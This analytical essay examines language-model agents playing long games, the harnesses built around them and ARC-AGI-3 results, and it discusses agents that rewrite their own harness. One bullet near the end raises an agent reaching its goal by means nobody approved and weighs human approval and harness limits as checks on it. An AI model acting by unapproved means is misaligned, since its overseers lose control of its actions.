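NYU also reports the claim that language models have no way to build up and refine knowledge over a long period of play. This is true of the model itself, which doesn't change as it plays. It is less convincing for an agent that can save files, such as the Minecraft agents that keep adding to a stock of helper functions.

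By November 2026, Togelius was describing many successes in delegating work to agents outside games. *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) says that agents are now superhuman at coding and mathematics in some senses, and that a person can give one a research idea and get back a finished paper. He finds the typical result solid, rather boring and terribly written. This doesn't contradict what he said in March, because much of the research in his field consists of writing and running code. But it limits how far the argument from games applies, since a model can fail at a small arcade game and still be worth trusting with a set of experiments.

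### How old the verdict is

The interview took place in March 2026, so "all of them" cannot include the models that won Minecraft, NetHack and Portal that autumn. The newest model in Li and colleagues' paper is Gemini 3 Flash, so the paper has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Several of the other models it tested were small versions even when they were new.

Scores on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, give some idea of how much might have changed. The benchmark consists of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in the more favourable of two harnesses. That run cost about $19,000, and ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

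A conclusion drawn in March that models could not play unfamiliar games was therefore wrong about turn-based puzzles by the autumn. ARC-AGI-3 is harder than GVGAI-LLM in one respect, because the player has to work out the rules, so Astra would probably do better on Togelius's benchmark than the models of 2025 did. That is a guess until somebody runs the test. Boulderdash has fast enemies, and success at puzzles that wait for the player is little evidence that a model could handle them.

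The main exception at the time of the interview was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had beaten Pokémon Blue in May 2025. AInauten's *why are large language models so terrible at video games* notes that the model was far slower than a human, repeated bizarre mistakes and relied on custom software. The autumn wins were still slow and still included odd mistakes, but they relied less on custom software, at least in NetHack, where the model wrote the software itself.

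### Games that do not wait

Speed is a separate problem, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily solve it, because it may think for longer. Without the pauses in the Portal run, the character would have stood idle more than 90% of the time.

Many of the other results have the same weakness. NetHack waits indefinitely for the player's next key, and ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based. Even in GVGAI-LLM, the sceptics' own benchmark, the software advances the game only after the model has replied, although enemies in several of the games move on their own. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether models can respond in time, which is one of the things they are worst at.

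The delay hurts the character in two ways. It is an easy target while it waits for instructions, and those instructions are out of date when they arrive. If a model takes 20 seconds to answer and a monster takes three seconds to cross the room, even a perfect answer comes 17 seconds too late.

The Minecraft win is the best available reply, because the game kept running while the Gemini agents thought. Faldor and colleagues could have paused the run from a live dashboard at any time, but had no reason to intervene. The agents wrote programs in advance to handle quick decisions, since a running program does not have to wait for the model. People do something similar when they practise a movement until it needs no thought.

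But the agents could win despite being slow because their characters came back after every death. In NetHack, death is final, but the game did not advance until the agent moved. None of the three autumn wins combined time pressure with mistakes that the agent could not undo, a combination that would worry someone handing over control of a vehicle or factory machinery.

KradleBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests the speed objection more directly because it runs Minecraft tasks in real time. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one that won NetHack, led overall, but an expert human won the combat tests by a wide margin. This fits the objection, since every second of delay matters in a fight and there is no time during one to write a better program and fix its errors.

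Unlike Togelius's verdict, this result concerns one of the strongest models available in December 2026, so the sceptics' case doesn't rest only on old evidence. The comparison was with an expert, though, and an ordinary player might have done much worse. The result also concerns only one kind of task, in which a player who takes 20 seconds to think can be attacked. That isn't a risk in spreadsheet work, so the objection is a reason to keep models away from fast-moving situations, or to give them fast programs to supervise, but not much of a reason to doubt their planning.

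### The runs nobody hears about

The wins that reach the news may give a badly distorted idea of how often models win. People announce it when a model finishes a famous game, but when an agent spends three days in the first cave, they usually switch it off and don't report it.

Selective reporting can make an agent look much more reliable than it is. Suppose people have an agent attempt a game 2,000 times, and it wins 100 times and fails 1,900 times. If they publish every win but only one in twenty failures, readers hear of 100 wins and 95 failures, so the agent appears to win about half the time when it actually wins 5% of the time.

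All three autumn wins are open to this suspicion to some degree. An enthusiast announced the Portal run after it had succeeded. The company that makes Gemini published the Minecraft run and had an obvious interest in a good result. Kenny's NetHack win is less suspect because Kenny had also published the earlier failures.

One long failure became public because Vals AI, an independent company that evaluates models, streamed GPT-6 Astra playing Minecraft on Twitch for 141 hours. According to *《我的世界》苦力怕坏事做尽 给AI炸到自闭种土豆* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM based on IGN's reporting, the agent built a semi-automatic farm for blaze rods, collected six of them, and killed several Endermen for three ender pearls. It put everything in a wooden chest at its camp, next to the bed where it would reappear after dying. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest, the bed and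 nearly all the valuables. The agent spent the next several hours planting potatoes.

3DM presents the explosion as the end of a run that was on course for the dragon, which is generous to the agent. Each Eye of Ender takes one pearl, and the Gemini team carried twelve eyes to its stronghold, so an agent with three pearls after so many hours was probably still a long way from finishing. The failure is a useful corrective to the NetHack and Portal wins because it involved the same model, but it doesn't show how often Astra fails. Reporters picked it up because an AI farming potatoes is funny, and a run in which the agent walked in circles would have attracted much less attention.

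The evidence for failure is also selective. A benchmark that every model fails makes a good headline, and companies have often replaced the tested models by the time the paper appears. Readers who see only viral wins and the worst benchmark results get an exaggerated picture of both the models' successes and their failures.

Benchmark win rates account for every loss, but there is no such figure for the celebrated long runs. Li and colleagues, for example, report that Gemini 3 Flash won 4% of its RealSokoban games, or one in 25.

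The solution is to announce a set of runs before they start and publish all of them. Google's researchers published one run. A hundred would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points. At list prices, if each run cost as much as the Minecraft win, the total would be roughly $52,000, a small sum for a company of Google's size.

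## The case that the harness decides the result

When people report that an AI has won or failed at a game, they usually name the model, as in "Gemini killed the dragon" or "Astra planted potatoes." Supporters of a third position object that this credits or blames the model for what the software around it, the harness, did. They think a person can trust only the whole system with a goal, and that the harness may hold much of the plan.

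milkkarten (2026), in *Continual Harness*, a forum post by an author of the paper with that title, puts it most strongly: "Long-horizon embodied agency is a harness problem, not a model-scale problem." Embodied agency here means steering a character through a world it can only partly see, as in Pokémon. Karten and colleagues are more cautious in their paper on the PokéAgent Challenge, where they treat every score as the joint work of a model and its harness.

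The cautious claim is hard to dispute, but the strong one needs evidence. Pokémon is a good source of it because people have tested many models on the same few games with very different amounts of help.

### What each part of a harness decides

A person playing Pokémon on a Game Boy has to read the screen, keep track of where the character is, choose a destination and a route, press the buttons, notice when something has gone wrong and remember what happened. A harness can take over any of these jobs.

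Reading the screen is often the first task the harness takes over from the model. The console stores the character's position, the health of each creature and the text of each conversation in its memory, and software can copy all this to the model as text. The model then doesn't have to work out what is on the screen, and it can tell it has hit a wall because its coordinates haven't changed. According to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the Game Boy's raw pixels despite excellent scores on vision tests, so the harness supplied text from the game's memory.

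In the blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that "vision-only" was mostly a marketing term. Some harnesses that supposedly showed the model only the screen also gave it coordinates every turn, and one never sent it a screenshot. Only one relied purely on screenshots, and it could not store memories, so its runs ended after 100 turns.

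A map shows which squares the character can walk on and which parts of an area it has yet to explore. In 2025, Gemini's harness gave it a small text map and more detailed labels than Claude received. Gemini's run had taken about 68,000 actions when Claude's had taken about 215,000, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warns against treating this as a clear win for Gemini, because neither model was good at reading Pokémon screens and Gemini had more text to make up for it.

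With a pathfinder, the model outputs a destination and a program works out every step. The PokéAgent harness uses A*, a standard search method. A* gives each square a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the number remaining. It always extends the route from the square with the lowest score. If h never overestimates the steps remaining, A* finds a shortest route.

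The source of the pathfinder's map matters a great deal. Two teams in the PokéAgent Challenge, Anthonys and Deepest, used A*. Anthonys read the walkable squares from the game's memory, which can include ground the agent has never seen. Deepest allowed only squares the agent had already observed, so the model still had to explore.

Hints replace the model's own choice of what to do next. Deepest gave its model a guidebook with instructions to meet its rival on Route 103 and to choose Mudkip as its first creature, because Mudkip has an advantage over the first gym leader's team. The guidebook also included pictures of the buildings the model had to find, so it supplied a large part of the plan for the opening hours of the game.

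A critic is another model call that reviews what the agent has done. It takes over decisions such as whether a subgoal is complete and when to abandon a failing approach. Some critics also bring in new information. When the agent is stuck, the critic in the PokéAgent harness compares the agent's situation with the game's true map data. The critic in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a public stream run by the software engineer Joel Zhang, wrote a walkthrough from the model's training data. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's FAQ, describes the walkthrough as often incorrect or incomplete.

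Whoever designs the notes can decide for the model what is worth remembering. A form with boxes for the current goal and the team, for example, implies that those things matter. Hu provided a blank page to avoid this, and the model came up with its own headings for its team, items and milestones. Deepest's memory tool, by contrast, discarded anything older than ten turns.

The number of buttons a model can press at once affects how often it looks at the screen. Hu's instructions suggested one to five presses per turn, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3, often pressing A five times to get through a conversation. Sending several presses together saves money, but the model can't see what happens between them. If a wild creature appears after the second of five steps, the game applies the other three presses to the battle.

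Some of these parts, such as a blank page for notes or a critic that only rereads the record, would be useful in almost any task. Others, such as a guidebook or a program that reads the character's position from Pokémon's memory, work for only one game. Someone with a new task has to build the game-specific parts from scratch, so a win that relied on them is weaker evidence that the system will work elsewhere.

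### Pokémon with less and less help

Jev, a decision-making model rather than a language model, had the most help. Its developer announced in September 2026 that it had finished Pokémon Red in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev picked from a list of prepared choices and that Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. Its goals were also set in advance. When Jev had to choose the buttons itself, it could not leave the first town.

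Jev therefore went from finishing the game to barely starting it when the prepared options were removed. Whoever wrote the options and goals had done most of the planning, and a language model helped with the rest. This is weak evidence about what language models can do alone, but it is a good reason to check which options an agent had before judging its win.

Gemini Plays Pokémon left much more to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own destinations and either plotted a route or used a second copy of Gemini to find one. It first finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, with the game paused while it reasoned. Zhang was still changing the harness during that run. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* says the changes improved the model's general reasoning and included no walkthroughs or directions for areas such as Mt. Moon.

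Even general improvements to the harness can carry information about the game, though. If a developer watches an agent fail in a cave and then adds a better way to track explored squares, the developer, not the agent, has diagnosed the problem. With the original harness, the agent might have stayed in the cave.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stream's system was the first AI to complete Pokémon Blue, a harder fan-made version of Yellow, and Crystal without losing a battle. Zhang did less of the work as the project went on. By Crystal, according to milkkarten, the model was improving the harness itself. It named its own strategies, wrote tables of how the switches in a puzzle worked, and turned loopholes into reusable routines.

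Claude Fable 5 had far less help when it finished Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the model worked from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to understand the similar graphics of Pokémon Red.

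Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. Hu therefore built a harness of about 800 lines to match the description. Each turn, Fable 5 got one screenshot and its own notes, and could press the console's eight buttons or rewrite the notes. The harness compacted the history every 20 turns. The game, a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, kept running while the model generated its response.

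In July 2026, Fable 5 used this harness to win the first badge in 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. It beat four more trainers on the next stretch of road before reaching Hu's limit of 2,000 turns. Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars at most. This single run covered only one of the eight badges, so it makes Anthropic's claim more believable but doesn't confirm it.

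Even this harness contained lessons a person had learned from failures. In an earlier run, a small model wrote in its notes that it couldn't move in any direction, then acted as if this were true for more than 1,800 turns. Hu added an instruction to treat notes as guesses and test them again. The instruction isn't specific to Pokémon, but it might keep a run from failing.

Without the guidebook, the model also still has what it learned about the game in training. Hu had told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but 141 turns before the game mentioned an item called Oak's Parcel, the model wrote in its notes that it had to collect it. Its training had already given it some of the plan that a thicker harness would have supplied.

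### A competition between harnesses

These runs differ in too many ways to separate the model's effect from the harness's. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition held from July to December 2025, was an attempt to separate them better. More than 100 teams took part across two tracks.

In the battling track, programs fought each other with teams of Pokémon. Each player chooses a move without knowing the opponent's choice, and much of the opposing team is hidden at first. In the speedrunning track, an agent had to play Pokémon Emerald from the start until it beat the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while the agent thought, so slow thinking made its run longer.

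Language models did badly in the battles. The top entries all used reinforcement learning or search, and teams that had extended the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments. The language models lost some battles because their agents ran out of time or switched to a cruder method to avoid doing so. Karten and colleagues have since added a ranking with almost unlimited thinking time.

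Only six of the 22 teams in the speedrunning track passed all 15 milestones. These are some of their times in hours and minutes, with human times and two of the organisers' results for comparison.

| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 0:18 |
| Heatz (first place) | A language model's scripts, turned into trained neural networks | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | Reinforcement learning | 1:15 |
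| Average human | | 1:22 |
| Anthonys (third) | Language model in a harness | 1:29 |
| Deepest (fifth) | Gemini 2.5 Flash in a harness | 2:04 |
| Organisers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash (average) | 2:24 |
| Organisers' harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (range) | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Heatz, the winning entry, used a language model mainly before the race. The model split the route into subgoals, wrote a program and a success test for each one, and revised whatever failed. The team then trained neural networks to imitate and improve on the programs, and the networks found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary fights. The language model had worked out much of the plan, but Heatz didn't have to consult it at every step during the game.

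Without a harness, the leading models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue loops. Karten and colleagues conclude that models need a harness to make any progress on this task.

The organisers also compared their harness with three general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The coding agents received screenshots, the map and a pathfinder to help them see and navigate, but they still lost track of their progress and wrongly assumed they had finished parts of the game. The organisers' harness did better, most likely because it added a lasting store of knowledge and critics that checked the agent's progress.

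This is some of the best evidence for the third position, because the same models succeeded in one harness and struggled in another. However, the organisers designed the winning harness specifically for this game and compared it with tools made for programming. They also found that giving their agent access to Pokémon wikis sometimes made it do worse, because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game.

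The same experiment is also evidence that the result depends on the model as well as the harness. With the harness held fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fastest run took more than two and a half times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average, and its slowest took more than eight times as long as that average.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

If people can improve an agent by watching it fail and editing its harness, a model might be able to do the same. Karten, Zhang and colleagues set out to automate what Zhang had been doing by hand. Their system, Continual Harness, lets the agent change its standing instructions, memory, saved skills and sub-agents (further calls to the model with special jobs).

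A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the game, then checks and combines what the agent has learned. It uses that record and the current harness to rewrite the harness's four parts during the run, and the agent carries on from where it was. The model's parameters don't change.

If the agent keeps losing time to a sliding-floor puzzle, the Refiner could save a memory of the rule that explains the floor and a skill containing a sequence of moves that works. The agent can then run the skill the next time it meets such a floor instead of working out the puzzle again.

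In *Continual Harness*, a later blog post with the same title as the paper, Karten reports that saved skills produced 62% of the actions the agent carried out in the 25 small games of an ARC-AGI-3 test. This doesn't show how much worse the agent would have done without them, but it was clearly using the skills it saved.

Nobody can replay a run to check whether editing the harness partway through helped. A false lesson can then affect everything that follows, as it did for the small model that believed it couldn't move. Karten names stronger checks on the evidence as the next step. *Prime Agent* (2026), a general-purpose agent with Continual Harness built in, records why it made each edit and what the edit should achieve, and can return to an earlier version.

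*Self-Harness* (2026) avoids the problem by working on tasks it can repeat. A model attempts a set of tasks, software groups the failures by type, and the same model proposes small changes to its harness. The system then tests each change on the tasks it used to find the failures and on others it had set aside, and keeps the change only if it passes. The set-aside tasks guard against a fix that works only for the cases that prompted it. Few real-world jobs allow so many repeated attempts, so an agent in the middle of a long project would usually lack this safeguard.

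A small model can write useful parts of a harness. In a chess competition, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, researchers had Flash write code to check its own moves and fix that code using feedback from the game. The code prevented every illegal move in 145 text-based games, and Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a further experiment, Flash wrote a complete program for choosing moves, which could play without calling the model.

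This kind of self-improvement has limits. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that a capable coding model can diagnose and repair its own harness, but that a small or specialised model needs a stronger model to do this. Preventing illegal moves is also an easy goal, because the game reports each one immediately.

### If the model can build the harness

Optimists reply that these results support their own view, because a model that writes the tools, keeps the notes and repairs the instructions deserves credit for the harness it produces. The agent that won NetHack built its own harness, and in Crystal the Gemini agent did much of what Zhang had done for it in Blue. Fable 5 then finished FireRed without most of the harness parts earlier models had needed.

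Zhang's comparison of two generations of Gemini supports this reply. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, both models played in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. This was only one race, but the gap is too large to explain by a few lucky battles. The harness also let the models make tools as they played, so the better model may have ended up with a better harness.

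In August 2026, Hu removed even more help in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, deleting the advice about how many buttons to press and letting the model decide how to use its notes. Fable 5 progressed faster than it had in FireRed. Sapphire is a different game, so Hu can't say that removing the advice helped, but the model evidently didn't depend on it.

Both sides can be right about different models. Suppose an older model finishes no games with a thin harness and all of them with a thick one, while a newer model finishes all of them with either. The harness then determines whether the older model finishes but makes no difference to the newer one. Pokémon results seem to have followed roughly this pattern between 2025 and the summer of 2026. The claim that long tasks are a harness problem and not a model problem fairly described the models in the PokéAgent Challenge, but it is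 hard to reconcile with Fable 5's run.

The pattern may not hold for harder or less familiar tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, but it scored 99.95% in the harness that Strands Agents promotes in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Comparisons over time are also less controlled than they look. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, the harness changed often even during Claude's long-running attempt at Pokémon Red.

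For someone deciding whether to delegate a task, who has to do the work matters more than who deserves the credit. If the agent builds the harness in an hour, it takes almost no effort from the user, but if an engineer has to refine it for months while watching the agent fail, the user has not really handed over the task yet.

### Where the three positions disagree

The optimists, the sceptics and those who credit the harness all accept that agents have finished long games. They disagree about what will happen when the conditions change, and most of that disagreement is about five questions.

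- **Can an agent work out the goal and the rules of an unfamiliar game?** Optimists expect it to explore and build what it needs. Sceptics suspect that it has been relying on guides it saw in training. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), one system cleared several milestones in Pokémon Red but never left the first town of the fan-made Pokémon Brown, although the harness was the same.
- **Can an agent hold a plan over thousands of steps?** If better models do this on their own, the need for elaborate memory systems should shrink. If they don't, success will continue to depend on how people design notes, summaries and checks on progress.
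- **What happens when an agent gets stuck?** An optimist expects the agent to notice and try something else, as the Minecraft team eventually did with the dragon's crystals. The other two camps expect that a critic, a stronger model or a person will often have to step in.
- **Does success in games carry over to real work?** A skill that belongs to the model should be useful in many jobs. Help that belongs to a Pokémon harness is useful only in Pokémon, and someone would have to build the equivalent for an accounts department.
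- **What keeps an agent from reaching its goal by means nobody approved?** Someone who trusts the model will rely on its judgement, and a sceptic will want a person to approve important actions. Someone who thinks in terms of systems will put the limits into the harness, so that the agent can't take certain actions however useful they seem.

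## Whether models can find the goal and the rules in an unfamiliar game

The models that won in Minecraft, NetHack and Portal may have just followed a walkthrough (a written guide to completing a game) that they remembered from training, rather than working out how to win. If so, their wins are poor evidence of how a model would do in a game that nobody has written about.

### What a model remembers of a famous game

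Claude Fable 5's early note about Oak's Parcel is one of many examples from Pokémon that support the objection. In 2025 Gemini got much further than an early Claude model, largely because it remembered that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that a Pokémon has to cut down. Later Claude models knew the rough order of the plot, where to get the special moves that open new areas, and about where some caves come out.

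This knowledge amounts to a list of subgoals, even for a model that has been told only to "become champion".

Models seem to retain very little about individual puzzles, though. Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept dismissing a key it needed that was lying on the floor. Claude Opus 4.6 spent months pushing boulders in the last cave because it didn't recognise the floor switches the boulders had to land on. Many walkthroughs explain both places. The objection therefore explains how a model can choose where to go next in Pokémon, but not how it solves the puzzles there.

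A game that came out after the model's training is a better test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick had GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, play a randomized daily challenge in one such game, Slay the Spire 2, and the model won. But the game is a sequel to a very popular card game, and its cards have their effects printed on them, so the model didn't have to discover the goal or most of the rules.

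### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes that help. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, to measure how well AI copes with problems it hasn't prepared for. The foundation set up a small game studio, which built 135 new games. Each has at least six levels and is played on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The game changes only when the player acts. On each turn, the player sees the grid and chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell.

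Nobody explains to the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to finish a level. The instructions for models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and then cover only the format of the reply. The Minecraft agents knew they had to kill a dragon, but here the player also has to find out what counts as winning.

The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities the games are meant to test. Suppose a grid shows a white square, some grey blocks and a red outline.

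- **Exploration** is acting in order to learn something. The player presses each key and sees the white square move.
- **Modelling** is turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next. The square can push one grey block, but not two in a row.
- **Goal-setting** is working out what to aim for. A block is exactly the size of the red outline, so perhaps it belongs there.
- **Planning and execution** is finding a sequence of pushes that gets the block into the outline, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

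The studio would have rejected this example because it is too much like Sokoban. Its designers had to make games unlike existing ones, and they used no letters, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and things fall. To check that two of their own games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

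Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so a model can't do well by memorizing the public set.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. The participants had no instructions either, and each person got a single attempt at a game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

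ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them. In the data that accompany its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

ARC Prize's baseline for a level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it (with an even number of people, the higher of the two middle counts). Excluding those who gave up makes the baseline more demanding than the performance of an average person who tried the level.

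### How the score works

If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

ARC Prize's documentation gives the maximum score for a level as 115%. The equation in the technical report also squares the cap, but the surrounding text gives 115% too. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time without losing points.

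On a level with a baseline of 40 actions, an agent that also needs 40 scores 100%. One that needs 50 scores (40/50)², or 64%, and one that needs 80 scores 25%. The software stops the agent at 200 actions, five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. An agent that needs only 30 actions would score 178%, but the cap limits it to 115%.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that plays the first five levels perfectly and fails the last scores at most 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

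Squaring makes the scores lower than many readers will expect. An agent that finished every level of every game with three times as many actions as the baseline would score 11%. The forum user momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that the formula is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best humans, and calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking" (choosing the analysis that gives the desired result).

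The complaint about the human figure is fair, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games under the same formula. In April 2026 ARC Prize made the formula more lenient by changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raising the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, but this added only about half a percentage point to scores. Even 48% is about a hundred times the best model's score at launch, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the gap between people and models.

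### From half a per cent to eight

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models did not beat the top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize read 160 records of those two models' games, including their reasoning. It called one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". A world model is an agent's representation of how its environment works, which it uses to predict what an action will do. The models could see an action's immediate effect but fitted it into a mistaken idea of the whole game. In the example with the grey blocks, a model might correctly learn that the square pushes blocks, then wrongly conclude that the aim is to clear them off the board.

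In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this scandalously high compared with every other general-purpose language model's score, but raised the question of how a model that could work on open mathematical problems could solve so few games that most people find fairly easy.

OpenAI's researchers found part of the answer in the harness software. After every action, the software discarded the private reasoning that the model writes for itself before answering. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids.

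The researchers kept the reasoning from one turn to the next and used compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The researchers had told the model nothing new about the games, so at least some of the earlier failures came from poor memory and not from an inability to infer rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to perceiving shapes and positions in a grid of numbers. Perception probably matters, but the score nearly tripled after OpenAI's change even though the grids stayed the same.

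### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses that handle memory differently. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that a company has built for its own model, which for Astra means keeping the private reasoning between turns and compacting long histories. Neither harness contains hints about the games.

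ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. These are the results on the 55 semi-private games, with the cost of each full run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
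| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores that news reports usually compare come from different effort levels. The Provider Adapter raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% at high effort, a gain of 45 points, and from 62.7% to 98.6% at max effort, a gain of 36 points.

In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other, so there is no good reason to think high effort is really better than max.

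### Why more thinking cost less

With the Provider Adapter, the total cost fell each time ARC Prize raised the effort setting, even though the model writes more billable text per turn at higher effort. ARC Prize gives no reason, but the model probably took fewer turns. Each action requires another call to the model, which has to process the history again.

Thinking more before each action could make a level cheaper if it saves enough moves. As an invented example, suppose each call costs 10 cents for processing the history, plus 2 cents for thinking at low effort or 5 cents at high effort. A level that takes 100 actions at low effort costs $12. If high effort cuts that to 60 actions, the level costs $9.

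With the Standard harness, cost fell similarly as effort increased from medium. Low effort cost less than medium, perhaps because an agent that fails an early level incurs no costs on later ones.

Keeping the reasoning also saves money, since the model doesn't have to work out the same things twice. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Its runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall.

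Astra's Provider Adapter run at max effort still cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

### Fewer moves than a person

At max effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had expected that an AI that could solve the games would still need many more actions than a person, because it would have to try more things out.

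The low action count is some of the best evidence that the model didn't win by trying everything. Searching through possible moves uses up actions quickly, which lowers the score. An agent can use half as many actions as a successful human only if most of its actions either teach it something or bring it closer to finishing. ARC Prize describes the pattern in the strongest models as almost binary: once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

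People were at a disadvantage in this comparison. The testers had no scratch pad, about 20 minutes for each game, and little reason to limit their key presses, since their bonus was for finishing. Astra could work out a long sequence in writing before acting. The result therefore shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but not that it was quicker or cheaper.

### Writing the game down as rules

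Astra's notes suggest how it managed with so few actions. It converted each game into a compact notation of its own, with symbols for the objects, the controls and its planned moves.

In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured pieces. Astra recorded where to click for each operation as `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`. It wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where the first number in each step is a colour and the second is a length. In another game, wa30, a note recorded the turn number, the character's coordinates, and that the character was carrying nothing and facing west.

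A line like this replaces a grid of 4,096 cells with the few facts that matter, and it fits into the notes that the Standard harness carries forward. The model can also use it to test a plan in its reasoning, where mistakes don't count as actions. If Astra's notes record that one click lengthens a piece by one cell, Astra can check before clicking whether three clicks would make the piece hit a wall.

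ARC Prize has seen other models keep similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. The notes show that the model had identified objects and rules in games it had never seen, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. They don't prove that this notation caused the high score.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, which gives the model a sandbox for running its own code, and there Astra turned the rules into programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a way through. It added a second program when it discovered the rules of combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Another script compared the predictions with what happened on the grid to detect when Astra's rules were wrong.

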